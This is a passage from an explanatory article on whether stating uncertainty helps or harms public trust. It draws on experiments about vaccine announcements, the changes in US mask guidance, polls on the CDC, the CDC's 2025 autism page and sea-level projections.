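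The second official's case rests on consent. Vaccination is a medical procedure with small but known risks, and in some countries doctors must get the patient's informed consent first. Kerr and colleagues argue that when the aim is to inform, whether people understand and trust the evidence matters more than what they decide. Fewer people accepting the vaccine is then no more a failure than people trusting a number less after learning its margin of error. If the dam company asked the town to evacuate and admitted that moving frail residents is also risky, some families would stay, and they might be right to.

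A further argument appeals to the first official too: reassurance spends trust that the authorities will need later. Petersen expects openness to pay off when people need another dose or when the next health crisis comes. Suppose that reassurance gains *G* percentage points of uptake now and, because people trust the authorities less afterwards, costs *L* points in each of *n* later campaigns. Counting every vaccination equally, it pays only if

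$$G > nL$$

If vague reassurance gains 3 points in one campaign and loses 1 point in each later one (these figures are invented), the gain is gone after three more campaigns. The first official can correctly reply that a vaccination at the height of a deadly wave is worth more than a later one, so it would take more campaigns to cancel the gain. But if vague reassurance gains nothing in the first place, as Petersen and colleagues found, any later loss makes it a net loss.

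The evidence for *L* is thin. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% said that key information was missing, for example about harms and uncertainties. These are their own explanations, and some may have been justifying a view they already held. Asked which sample messages they found trustworthy, respondents ranked a fully transparent one no higher than one that gave only the benefit, in its most flattering form.

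Petersen's experiments measured how much trust people lose when they find a reassuring message vague. The loss is probably larger when events prove a confident message wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) found that people who had heard a confident announcement lost more trust after it proved wrong than people who had heard an uncertain one.

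## Vaccine announcements that were later contradicted

The experiments on error ranges and balanced leaflets collected ratings only once, right after people had read a message. They can therefore measure how much trust a hedge loses immediately, but not how much it might preserve if the facts change later. Batteux and colleagues collected ratings twice, before and after the message was contradicted.

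In November 2020, before most people had heard how well any COVID-19 vaccine worked, the researchers asked 328 British adults to imagine a government health official announcing a new vaccine on the news. In one version, the official confirmed that it was 60% effective. In the other, the official put it between 50% and 70% and said that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. All the participants then imagined that, a week later, they could book an appointment. In the scenario, they first looked up the most reliable new research, which put the effectiveness nearer 40%.

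The table gives the difference between the two groups' average ratings as *d*. In the right-hand column, people who had read the hedged announcement always gave more favourable ratings.

| | After the announcement | After the 40% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the official | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the official | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| How effective the vaccine seemed | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 |

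Batteux and colleagues had predicted that the hedged announcement would do worse at first, but it did not. Both groups trusted the official less after learning of the 40% figure, and the group that had heard the confident version lost more trust. If one person were then picked at random from each group, the person who had heard the hedged version would be more trusting about 60% of the time.

The hedge protected intentions to vaccinate less than it protected trust. Intentions fell significantly further after the confident announcement, but the remaining gap of 0.20 between the groups was not quite significant. Batteux and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of financial forecasts. When the forecasts proved wrong, people found forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty less trustworthy, but they did not pull out of the investment.

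### Two announcements that differ in many ways

The new figure of 40% contradicts both announcements because it is well below the 50% to 70% range. The official who hedged was also wrong, though by less, and still kept more trust than the other official.

It is hard to say what protected trust in the official who hedged, because the two announcements differ in several ways. The hedged one gives a range, a reason for the range and an admission that "there might be some things we don't know yet about the vaccine". It also makes weaker claims throughout. The confident official promises listeners "a very good chance" that the vaccine will work for them, while the hedged one promises "a chance". The confident official says that the vaccine will significantly drive down infections and that the government will be able to lift its restrictions. The hedged one qualifies these claims with "hopefully"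 and "may". Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences.

So the 0.34 compares a cautious announcement with one that oversells. Some of the trust may have been lost because the announcement promised an end to restrictions, which even a 60% effective vaccine might not have delivered. According to the 2026 meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues, it is a general problem in the field that the unhedged message asserts certainty in some experiments and only leaves out the uncertainty in others. "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective" asserts certainty. A dam company that wrote "There is a 2% chance that the dam will fail this winter" would only be leaving out the uncertainty, and might lose less trust if the figure changed.

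The hedged announcement is also about 50% longer, at 88 words to 59. Whatever effect the extra length had, people trusted the official who gave it as much as the one who gave the shorter announcement.

The speaker may matter as well. The participants already had little trust in the government, rating its handling of the pandemic at 2.13 out of 5. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people might see uncertainty as honesty in a politician but incompetence in a doctor, but they tested only announcements from a government official.

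Hedging sometimes lowers trust at the start. In an earlier experiment on an invented flu pandemic, which both Batteux and colleagues and Gretton and Mastroianni cite, people in Spain trusted a health ministry less when its announcement expressed uncertainty about the vaccine, even when it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. The ministry's wording was vaguer than the range of 50% to 70%, with phrases such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". By November 2020 people had also lived through months of changing COVID-19 science, so they may have expected an honest official to be unsure.

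### What a range does without the other changes

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, ran a cleaner comparison with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. They kept the central estimate the same and changed only what followed it. One group read the estimate alone, another also read a range, and a third read the range with two reasons why an exact figure wasn't possible. Some participants read about how well an invented vaccine worked and others about its serious side effects. Later in the survey, participants read that the manufacturer had reported new figures from a few months of use, which matched the worst value in the range.

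| | How well it works | Serious side effects |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 90% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Range | 83% to 97% | 1 to 6 in 10,000 |
| Later figure | 83% | 6 in 10,000 |
| Called the later figure "about as expected": | | |
| – after the estimate alone | 11% | 36% |
| – after the range | 30% | 46% |
| – after the range and reasons | 32% | 48% |

Seeing a range did not reduce initial willingness to have the vaccine. After the bad news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were significantly more willing than those who had seen only the estimate. The result for side effects was in the same direction but just short of significance.

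Stedtnitz and colleagues attribute the benefit to expectations. Someone who has read "between 83% and 97%" has already considered 83%, so the update surprises them less. The bottom rows of the table support this, though less strongly than the explanation would suggest. Even with the range, 59% of people said the vaccine had turned out a little less effective than expected, and they were right, because the manufacturer's best estimate had been 90%.

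The side-effect estimate tripled from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but more than a third of those who had read only the original estimate said the new number was about what they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suspect that both numbers seemed tiny. If people hardly notice a contradiction, hedging the original estimate can't prevent much loss of trust.

After the update, people who had seen a range also did not rate the vaccine's safety or effectiveness reliably higher than people who had not. That is appropriate, since both groups had by then read the same final figure. The experiment did not measure trust in the manufacturer, so it cannot confirm Batteux's result for trust in the source. It does show that a range can soften bad news without the modest tone and the admissions that Batteux's official added.

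Expectations cannot fully explain Batteux's result, because people who believed "between 50% and 70%" had no reason to expect 40%. The remark about things "we don't know yet" may have prepared them for surprises of any size. Or people may have judged the officials' honesty and concluded that the confident official had been trying to get them vaccinated.

### Whether the reason for the uncertainty adds anything

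A wrong percentage is a fairly mild error. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, tested a health authority that gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about safety. They had 800 people read an invented statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Participants then learned that new data did show a link, and rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after this news. The statement came in four versions:

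- with no uncertainty
- with uncertainty but no reason for it
- with uncertainty because few people had received the vaccine so far, which made the finding imprecise
- with uncertainty because the authority had not been able to keep track of every patient

People who had read about uncertainty lost less trust when the authority turned out to be wrong. This is a harder test than Batteux's because a reversal from "no link" to "a link" completely contradicts the original claim. Gretton and Mastroianni count both experiments among those in which the hedge did not lower initial trust.

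Giving reasons for the uncertainty seems to have added little. Dries and colleagues conclude that explaining uncertainty "does not appear to harm trust", which is a weaker claim than that it protected trust better than a bare admission did. With four groups of roughly 200 people, they could also have missed an effect of *d* = 0.1 in either direction. In the experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues, the reasons made hardly any difference to willingness, and may have done slight harm in one case. People who read that side effects might still emerge after the trial rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, which is reasonable given that they had learned the trial lasted only a few weeks.

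Organizations worried about length can give a sentence or two of reasons with little or no loss of trust, and people who want to judge the claim need those reasons. A resident who reads "We have no readings from the eastern end" knows which part of the dam to ask about, even if that wording protects the company's reputation no better than "the figure is uncertain".

A general warning that advice may change can also help. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) reminded some people that COVID-19 guidance had been inconsistent and described it to others as consistent. According to the University of Waterloo's *Reminders of ongoing advances in science instil trust in changing COVID-19 guidance*, the reminder reduced trust in health authorities, but not when the researchers first told people that recommendations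 follow the latest evidence and will keep changing.

This warning didn't specify which piece of advice was uncertain or why, so an agency could attach it to everything it publishes. The warning might then mean little. Gretton and Mastroianni also point out that participants learned of the changes indirectly, for example from invented people on social media, so an agency announcing its own reversal might get a different result.

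It is less clear whether the same message works after the change. In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people learned that doctors had changed their advice on antibiotics, and some then read that such changes are normal. The message did not make the doctors more credible, but the change had not made them less credible, so the experiment could not show whether the message restores lost credibility.

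### Advice that helped some people and may have put off others

Batteux and Dries report average effects, which can hide opposite reactions, as they did in the trial of balanced vaccine leaflets. Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, looked for such differences using advice about cleaning mobile phones rather than advice about vaccines.

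They first asked 596 Americans how likely they were to sanitize their phones daily. Everyone then read that public health officials did not recommend it. For 298 participants, the statement added that officials were relying on one study, which had tested only landline phones and found no benefit. Participants next read that officials now recommended daily cleaning because new tests on mobile phones had found fewer illnesses among people who cleaned them. The researchers then asked how likely participants were to accept the new advice.

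Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan report their results as odds ratios. The odds of accepting advice are the number of people who accept it divided by the number who do not. If 66.8% of one group accept the advice, the group's odds are 66.8/33.2, or about 2.0. If 55% of a second group accept it, the odds are 55/45, or about 1.2. The odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the second's, here about 1.65. A ratio of 1 means that the groups do not differ, and a ratio below 1 means that the first group is less likely to accept. The published ratios differ somewhat from this simple calculation because they use all five points of the answer scale instead of a single yes-or-no split.

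| Before reading anything | Likely to accept the new advice: caveat | No caveat | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to clean phone daily (442 people) | 66.8% | 55.0% | 1.61 (1.15 to 2.25) |
| Likely to clean phone daily (154 people) | 82.1% | 93.4% | 0.54 (0.27 to 1.03) |

The caveat made people who had not been inclined to clean their phones more willing to start when the advice changed. It seems to have had the opposite effect on people already inclined to clean them, but the evidence for this is weaker. In that group, 14 of 78 people were reluctant with the caveat, compared with 5 of 76 without it, and the interval just includes 1.

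Taken at face value, the percentages imply that the caveat raised acceptance of the new advice across the whole sample from about 65% to 71%. Only a quarter of the sample had been inclined to clean their phones. If about half of an audience already favoured the officials' eventual advice, the caveat's gains and losses would cancel out.

It is unclear why the caveat would put off people who already agreed with the eventual advice. Learning that officials had once relied on a study of landlines may have made them doubt the officials' next study. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. That does not explain the phone result. The landline study contradicted the habits of people who cleaned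 their phones, so they should have minded its weaknesses least.

The landline detail also goes well beyond ordinary hedging, because an attentive reader can see from it that the evidence has almost nothing to do with the advice. People who read it were less willing to follow the original recommendation (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.47 to 0.84). Unlike in Batteux's experiment, the caveat had a clear drawback at the start. But the drawback was lower compliance with advice that people had little reason to follow, and Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan did not ask how much people trusted the officials.

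### How likely a correction must be

An organization choosing its wording does not know whether it will have to correct itself. Hedging is like paying for insurance, where the premium is any trust lost on the first day and the payout is the trust saved if the claim later proves wrong. Let *c* be the first cost, *s* the trust saved after a correction, and *p* the chance that a correction comes. If the first cost lasts, the hedged organization ends up *c* behind the confident one when nothing changes, and *s* − *c* ahead when a correction comes. On average, the hedge is worth

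$$(1-p)(-c) + p(s-c) = ps - c$$

so it pays if *p* is greater than *c*/*s*.

Batteux's experiment gives *s* = 0.34. In the pooled British experiments on news figures, the loss of trust in the source, *c*, was 0.03 for a range and 0.21 for the sentence "could be somewhat higher or lower". For hedging to raise trust on average, the chance of a correction has to exceed 0.03/0.34, or about 9%, with the range, and 0.21/0.34, or about 62%, with the vague sentence.

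The true saving could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.56, according to Batteux's 95% interval, which changes the answer a good deal:

| Trust saved after a correction (*d*) | Chance needed with a range | Chance needed with the vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 25% | never pays |
| 0.34 | 9% | 62% |
| 0.56 | 5% | 38% |

These percentages are an illustration, not a rule for communicators. The estimates of trust lost through hedging come from people who rated unnamed sources of statistics on seven-point scales, while the estimate of trust preserved after a correction comes from people who rated an official on the news on a five-point scale. Expressing both as *d* puts them in the same units but does not make them the same kind of trust. Batteux's official also gave a reason and a more modest message along with the range, so a range alone might preserve less trust. The comparison between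 the columns is more reliable than any single number in them. A hedge that barely reduces trust is worth using even if a correction is unlikely, while a vague hedge is worth using only if a correction is probable.

A revision counts as a correction only if it is large enough to look like an error. The dam company will almost certainly revise its 2% figure in January, when the new instruments arrive, but nobody will call it a mistake if the figure moves to 2.2%. Suppose the company thinks there is a one in five chance of a change large enough to look like an error. By the middle row of the table, adding "range between 1% and 4%" is then worth it, but adding only "could be somewhat higher or lower" is not.

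The formula also counts only trust at the end. If residents must decide tonight whether to leave, trust on the first day matters more than trust in January, and even a small initial loss of trust could be too much. But if that loss fades within days, hedging is worthwhile at lower chances than the table gives.

### One sitting and one correction

In all these experiments, the correction arrived within the same survey. Batteux's participants only imagined that a week had passed, and Stedtnitz and colleagues separated their two stages with questions on topics such as age and education. Over a real week or year, people forget what an official said, and someone who has forgotten the 60% figure will not feel misled by the 40%. Confident announcements would then be less risky than the experiments suggest. But Batteux and colleagues note that the news media tend to draw attention to contradictions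 in a crisis, so the public may get frequent reminders.

The announcements were also invented. Someone who only imagined getting a vaccine has less reason to be angry than someone who got it and then learns of a link to heart inflammation. In an interview with the science magazine Undark, published as *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries called her study "just an online study with a very artificial setup". She thought it reasonable that more openness might have prevented some of the distrust during the pandemic, but said she could not conclude this from her study. Her participants, like Batteux's, were mostly young and educated, and such people may be more comfortable with uncertainty than others.

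In most of the corrections, the vaccines also turned out to be less effective or less safe than first stated. Warnings about dams, storms and epidemics can instead overstate the danger, and people may then question whether they needed to leave home. Batteux and colleagues cite two experiments on forecasts that come a little closer to this problem, though neither tests it. In one, people found intelligence analysts more credible and less to blame after a terrorist attack if their forecast had stated its uncertainty. In the other, on geological forecasts, the researchers found no evidence that forecasters lost more or less credibility after an unlikely event if their forecast had been uncertain rather than certain.

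No study followed participants beyond a single correction. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty over time affect trust. People might come to see an agency that repeatedly hedges and then revises as unusually honest, or they might stop listening to it. An experiment with one announcement and one correction cannot show which would happen, and an agency in a long crisis has to keep issuing revisions without knowing which to expect.

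## Changes in US mask and vaccine guidance

US advice on masks reversed three times between February 2020 and July 2021. The experiments on contradicted announcements presented one correction within a single survey, whereas these reversals came months apart, and people had to shop, work and send children to school in between.

### From "NOT effective" to cloth masks

Officials hedged their early advice on masks, then stopped hedging. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, collected the early statements of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist. On 2 February 2020 he told CNN that wearing a mask "may be better than no mask, but it's not 100% protection". On 19 February *USA Today* quoted him as saying there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask", although he was speaking only of the United States at the time.

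Ten days later the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. According to CNN's *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns, US Surgeon General Wants Americans To Stop Buying*, he tweeted that they were "NOT effective" for the general public and, in the same sentence, that communities would be at risk if healthcare workers could not get them. There are good reasons why masks might help nurses but not the public (nurses spend hours beside sick patients and know how to fit a mask), but Adams did not give any.

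On 24 March the CDC was still telling healthy people that they did not need masks unless they were caring for someone infected. On 3 April its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* asked people to wear cloth coverings where they could not keep their distance, such as in grocery stores. The agency cited new evidence that people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and listed seven studies, two of which had come out within the previous week.

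All seven were about how the virus spreads, and none tested masks. Adams had claimed that a mask would not protect the person wearing it, while the April advice was mainly meant to protect other people from wearers who did not know they were infected. The CDC could have explained that both could be true, but it did not mention the earlier advice, so anyone who remembered "NOT effective" had to work out the connection alone. Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* reports that Adams admitted at that day's news conference that the guidance "has been confusing to the American people". President Trump said of wearing a mask, "I won't be doing it personally."

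The old advice was partly due to a shortage of masks. The new advice got around the shortage because people could make cloth coverings at home and the CDC still reserved medical masks for health workers. In June 2020 Fauci acknowledged that experts had worried about masks being "in very short supply", The Hill reported. He had also mentioned supply in a television interview on 8 March, when he said that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask" but that people could wear one if they liked, though it would not protect them perfectly and might leave doctors and nurses short. Greenberg (2020), in *Marco Rubio says Anthony Fauci lied about masks. Fauci didn't*, therefore rated Senator Rubio's accusation false.

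People remembered Fauci's flat statement longer than its qualifications, though. When an interviewer reminded him in 2022 how definitive he had been, he said he "would have analyzed it a little bit better" if he had to do it over again, according to PolitiFact.

Fauci was less candid about vaccines. He first suggested that the country would reach herd immunity once 60% to 70% of people were vaccinated, then raised the figure in steps to 85%. He later explained that the early numbers did not exactly match what he believed because he had adjusted them to what he thought the public would accept. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* distinguishes this failure from handling uncertainty badly, since Fauci had an estimate and gave the public a different one.

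### Masks off in May, back on in July

By July 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, said "Now's the time to wear a mask." The agency loosened this advice in stages the next spring, first for small indoor gatherings of vaccinated people and then outdoors. On 13 May 2021 it told fully vaccinated people they could go without masks almost everywhere.

Rochelle Walensky, Redfield's successor, sounded very sure when she said, "The science demonstrates that if you are fully vaccinated, you are protected," according to CBS News' *CDC says people fully vaccinated against COVID-19 can shed masks*. She also warned that the pandemic could worsen and that some of the old guidance might have to return. Her warning resembles the forewarning that protected trust in the experiment by Gretton and colleagues, but it had to compete with the president's talk of "a good day for the country".

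She said the change was based on new evidence, some of it only a week old. According to Good Morning America, the evidence covered how well the vaccines worked outside trials and against variants, and whether they stopped people passing on the virus. PBS reported that the administration was also under pressure to ease the rules, partly to show people what they would gain from vaccination. Both may have played a part, but the CDC cited only the evidence.

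Less than eleven weeks later, on 27 July, the CDC again asked vaccinated people to wear masks in indoor public places, in counties with at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people over seven days. Walensky explained this change better than the agency had explained its April 2020 change. In the briefing, transcribed in Rev's *CDC Updated Mask Guidelines Press Conference Transcript July 27* (2021), she told reporters that in May the CDC had believed vaccinated people did not pass on the Alpha variant. The Delta variant had since taken over, and vaccinated people who caught it carried about as much virus as unvaccinated people did. She did not overstate the risk, saying that "some vaccinated people" infected with Delta "may be contagious" and that unvaccinated people still accounted for the vast majority of transmission.

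Reporters could not check any of this that day. When one asked how many vaccinated people had spread the virus, Walensky said that investigations were continuing and gave no number. The CDC published some of the data three days later. In *Statement from CDC Director Rochelle P. Walensky, MD, MPH on Today's MMWR* (2021), she confirmed that the decision was based partly on unpublished results.

The virus had changed between May and July, so the May advice may have been right when the CDC gave it. It still looked like an error to people who had been told the science was clear. The guidance for schools changed even faster. On 9 July the CDC said vaccinated pupils and teachers did not need masks, and 18 days later it recommended masks for everyone in schools.

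### How people made sense of the changes

Hodson, Reid and colleagues (2023), in *Heuristic responses to pandemic uncertainty*, interviewed 27 Canadians in June and July 2020, a few months after the mask advice changed. They asked how each person would respond if researchers later found that current information about masks, or about vaccines, was wrong. They then counted the mental shortcuts that people used in answering:

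| Shortcut | Effect on the response | Masks | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Science always changes" | Usually accepting | 12 | 12 |
| Trust in the source | Usually accepting | 4 | 3 |
| "We have believed this for a long time" | Usually resistant | 2 | 11 |
| Emotion, such as fear or shock | Usually resistant | 1 | 4 |

Most people responded well to the idea of new mask science, but 20 of the 27 responded badly to new vaccine science. They expected science to change in both cases. They reacted differently because they had grown up believing that vaccines work, while few had held any view about masks for long.

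These counts are small and come from a mostly well-educated group in a country where trust in health authorities is high. The questions were also hypothetical. One participant said she understood why officials revise their statements, but that it still looked less credible "when it flip flops".

Participants in another Canadian study, *Canadian public perceptions and experiences with information during the COVID-19 pandemic*, discussed the actual reversal on masks, and most were frustrated. One complained that officials had first discouraged masks and then encouraged them with "no explanation as to why". The CDC did roughly this on 3 April, when it gave a reason for its new advice without mentioning the old advice.

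Based on their interviews, Hodson and colleagues recommend that officials tell people early that the science will change and, when it does, explain why the old advice once seemed right before replacing it. They also describe two cases from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Australian officials told everyone that the virus was dangerous, later said that it endangered only some people, and met a backlash after barely explaining the change. Toronto officials stressed their uncertainty from the start and also lost public confidence, because people wanted answers that officials could not give.

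### Trust in the CDC since 2019

Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, gives the results of Gallup polls since 2003 that ask Americans how good a job federal agencies do. The share who rated the CDC's work excellent or good fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021. It stayed at 40% or 41% until 2024, then fell to 31% in 2025 and 26% in September 2026. It had also dropped before the pandemic, to 50% in 2014, the year Ebola reached the United States, but was back at 66% by 2017.

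Only about 600 people answered the question in 2026. If about as many answered in 2025, chance could just barely explain the latest fall, of five points, but the earlier falls are far too large to be due to chance.

Other surveys give higher numbers because they ask a different question. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2026, down from 77% a year earlier. Gallup's question is about the source, while the Harvard question is closer to trust in the claim. Someone can think the agency is doing a poor job and still follow its advice. *Americans' trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that only 12% trusted the recommendations "a great deal". Trust was higher for state and local health agencies,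 at 66% and 70%.

Scientists in general lost less public trust. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in them fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, and was 76% a year later.

### Why the reversals cannot take all the blame

Gallup did not ask about the CDC in 2020, so the fall from 64% to 40% could reflect anything that happened between the 2019 and 2021 surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of the CDC's advice on face masks* (2021) includes several events besides the changes in mask advice. In September 2020 the CDC issued guidelines on when closed schools could safely reopen. In January 2021 a new president ordered people to wear masks in federal buildings and while travelling, and the CDC followed with an order that made it a violation of federal law to refuse a mask on a plane or bus. A parent who rated the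 agency poorly in 2021 might have been angry about the changing advice, the legal order or a year of lessons at home, and Gallup's question does not distinguish between these reasons.

The party figures make the reversals look even less like the main cause. The share of Republicans who rated the CDC's work as good or excellent fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. Democrats heard the same reversals, but 65% of them still gave the agency those ratings in 2024, about the same share as the whole public in 2019. Then Trump returned to office, and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced the agency's leaders and cut back its vaccine recommendations. By 2026 the Democratic figure had fallen to 20%, with no mask reversal to explain it, while the Republican figure had risen from 19% to 32%. The Harvard poll found the same split, with trust rising only among Republicans, from 63% to 67%,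 according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (2026).

The reversals may still have contributed. Nine months after the interview, Rubio accused Fauci in a tweet of lying about masks, so the change of advice had given a politician something to quote. Partisanship and the reversals could have worked together in this way, and the surveys would show only their combined effect. To measure the effect of the reversals alone, researchers would need a group that lived under the same closures and mandates but heard consistent advice, and no such group existed.

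*Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* (Mainous, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2022 survey of 5,842 American adults. Respondents reported how often expert recommendations seemed to change, how often they seemed to contradict one another, and how much they trusted various sources for information about cancer. Of those who often saw experts contradict one another, 61% had high trust in government health agencies, compared with 82% of the rest.

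People who see change in guidance also tend to see conflict, so Mainous and colleagues put both perceptions into one model. People who saw little conflict had 2.86 times the odds of trusting the agencies highly (95% interval 1.96 to 4.15). Seeing little change had no clear association with trust (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.62 to 1.46). People may forgive changing advice more easily than disagreement among experts, which would help an agency that revises its guidance and explains how the new version follows from the old.

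The survey can't establish that, because it asked everyone only once, and people who already distrust the government may notice more contradictions. The model controlled for age, income, education and several other things, but not for political party, which appears to matter most in the Gallup figures.

In August 2022, after a review she had ordered that spring, Walensky conceded that the CDC's performance in the pandemic had fallen short and announced a reorganization. The plan called for releasing data faster and writing guidance that ordinary people could understand. One aim, in the words of a CNN headline that Mainous and colleagues cite, was "restoring public trust". Gallup's figure did not change over the next two years, but this is only weak evidence against the reforms, since regaining trust might take longer.

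### The 2025 page on vaccines and autism

The CDC's website stated for years that "vaccines do not cause autism", but the agency replaced the page on 19 November 2025. The new version, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, calls that sentence "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a causal link between infant vaccines and autism. It also states that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies used the old sentence to prevent vaccine hesitancy. The old sentence remains as a heading, with an asterisk leading to a note that scientists have not found the root causes of autism. Choi and Weixel (2025) reported in The Hill that Kennedy has promoted the idea of a link for decades.

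Scientists immediately rejected the change. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called the new text false information. According to Pharmacy Times, she said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, clearly show no link between vaccines and autism. Autism and disability organizations also called the CDC's claim false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025).

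Polls taken afterwards found less trust, but they have the same problem as the mask surveys. In February 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found trust in the CDC at its lowest since the pandemic, but the government had also cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children a few weeks earlier. Trust then held steady until July, when 56% of adults had little or no confidence in federal agencies to make recommendations about childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026). In the Harvard poll, the share who thought childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57% in a year, but it had been 54% in 2019. The University of Copenhagen's randomized experiment provides better evidence about the page itself. People who read the new text trusted the CDC less than people who read the old one.

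### Telling an honest hedge from manufactured doubt

Part of the new page is accurate, which makes the whole harder to judge. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, called the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship" with autism. Researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine far more closely. A careful writer could have said that large studies of MMR found no link, that some other vaccines have had less direct study, and that nothing found so far gives good reason to suspect them.

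"Have not ruled out the possibility" is a different kind of statement, because no study can ever rule out a possibility completely. Suppose that 2% of children are autistic and that researchers compare 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 unvaccinated ones. Even if the two groups have exactly the same rate, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{500{,}000}} \approx 0.00055$$

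or about one child in 1,800. The study excludes any larger effect but not a smaller one. With ten times as many children the limit would be about one in 5,800, and "not ruled out" would still be true. It would be just as true of bread. An honest hedge therefore gives the size of the remaining doubt, as the dam company does with "range between 1% and 4%". The CDC gives no size, so a reader cannot tell whether the possible effect is large or too small to find.

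The CDC also holds evidence for and against a link between vaccines and autism to different standards. It discounts the studies that found no link with MMR because they look back at records and "cannot prove causation". It then says that the correlation between rising autism rates and the growing number of childhood vaccines "does merit further study", although a correlation over time is much weaker evidence than the studies it discounted.

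The CDC treats a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines in a similar way. The researchers reported no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders, but the CDC found in the supplementary tables a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Searching enough tables will probably turn up a result like this by chance. If none of 20 independent comparisons reflects a real effect, there is still about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level.

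When the CDC changed its mask guidance in April 2020, it cited seven recent studies, and when it changed the guidance in July 2021, it published data within three days. The four reviews at the centre of its autism page date from 1991 to 2021, and the last of them found no new studies. This doesn't prove that the new wording is wrong, because an agency may rightly correct an old overstatement without new evidence, and the CDC says it is doing so. But a correction should leave readers closer to what the evidence supports, and this one moved them towards a link that studies have repeatedly failed to find.

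Readers can use the same questions to detect false certainty. In February 2020, a reader could have asked Adams how he knew that masks were "NOT effective" and how much the shortage had influenced him.

Few people have time to read supplementary tables, so most will ask someone they trust. In the survey by Mainous and colleagues, 95% of respondents had high trust in doctors as a source of health information, and that share barely varied with how often respondents thought expert advice changed. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that Americans' confidence in their own providers was still high in August 2026, after their confidence in the country's health institutions had fallen.

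## Climate projections and the Himalayan glacier error

People who doubted the CDC's advice on masks could wait a few months to see whether it changed, but nobody can check a forecast of sea level in a hundred years that way, so people judge it by its wording and by what they think of climate scientists. Those scientists have a particular reason to fear hedging. According to historians, a handful of their colleagues, nicknamed the "merchants of doubt", held back public concern about global warming by calling the science too uncertain to act on. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty has this effect in an experiment published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019.

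### Between one foot and seven

*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. One group read that scientists expect the oceans to rise about 4 feet in the next century. Another group also read a worst case, and a third read both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet. Half the participants then read a second statement from scientists, that storm surge could make the effects "worse in unpredictable ways".

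High trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common among people who read the full range than among those who read only the 4-foot figure. Howe reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that readers of the full range also thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem. The statement about storms eliminated the gain in trust. Among people who read it, high trust was 4.9 points less common than among those who read only the 4-foot figure.

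Education and political party made no difference to these results. Similarly, van der Bles and colleagues found that people's prior attitude to the subject did not change how they reacted to a hedge in a text on global temperature.

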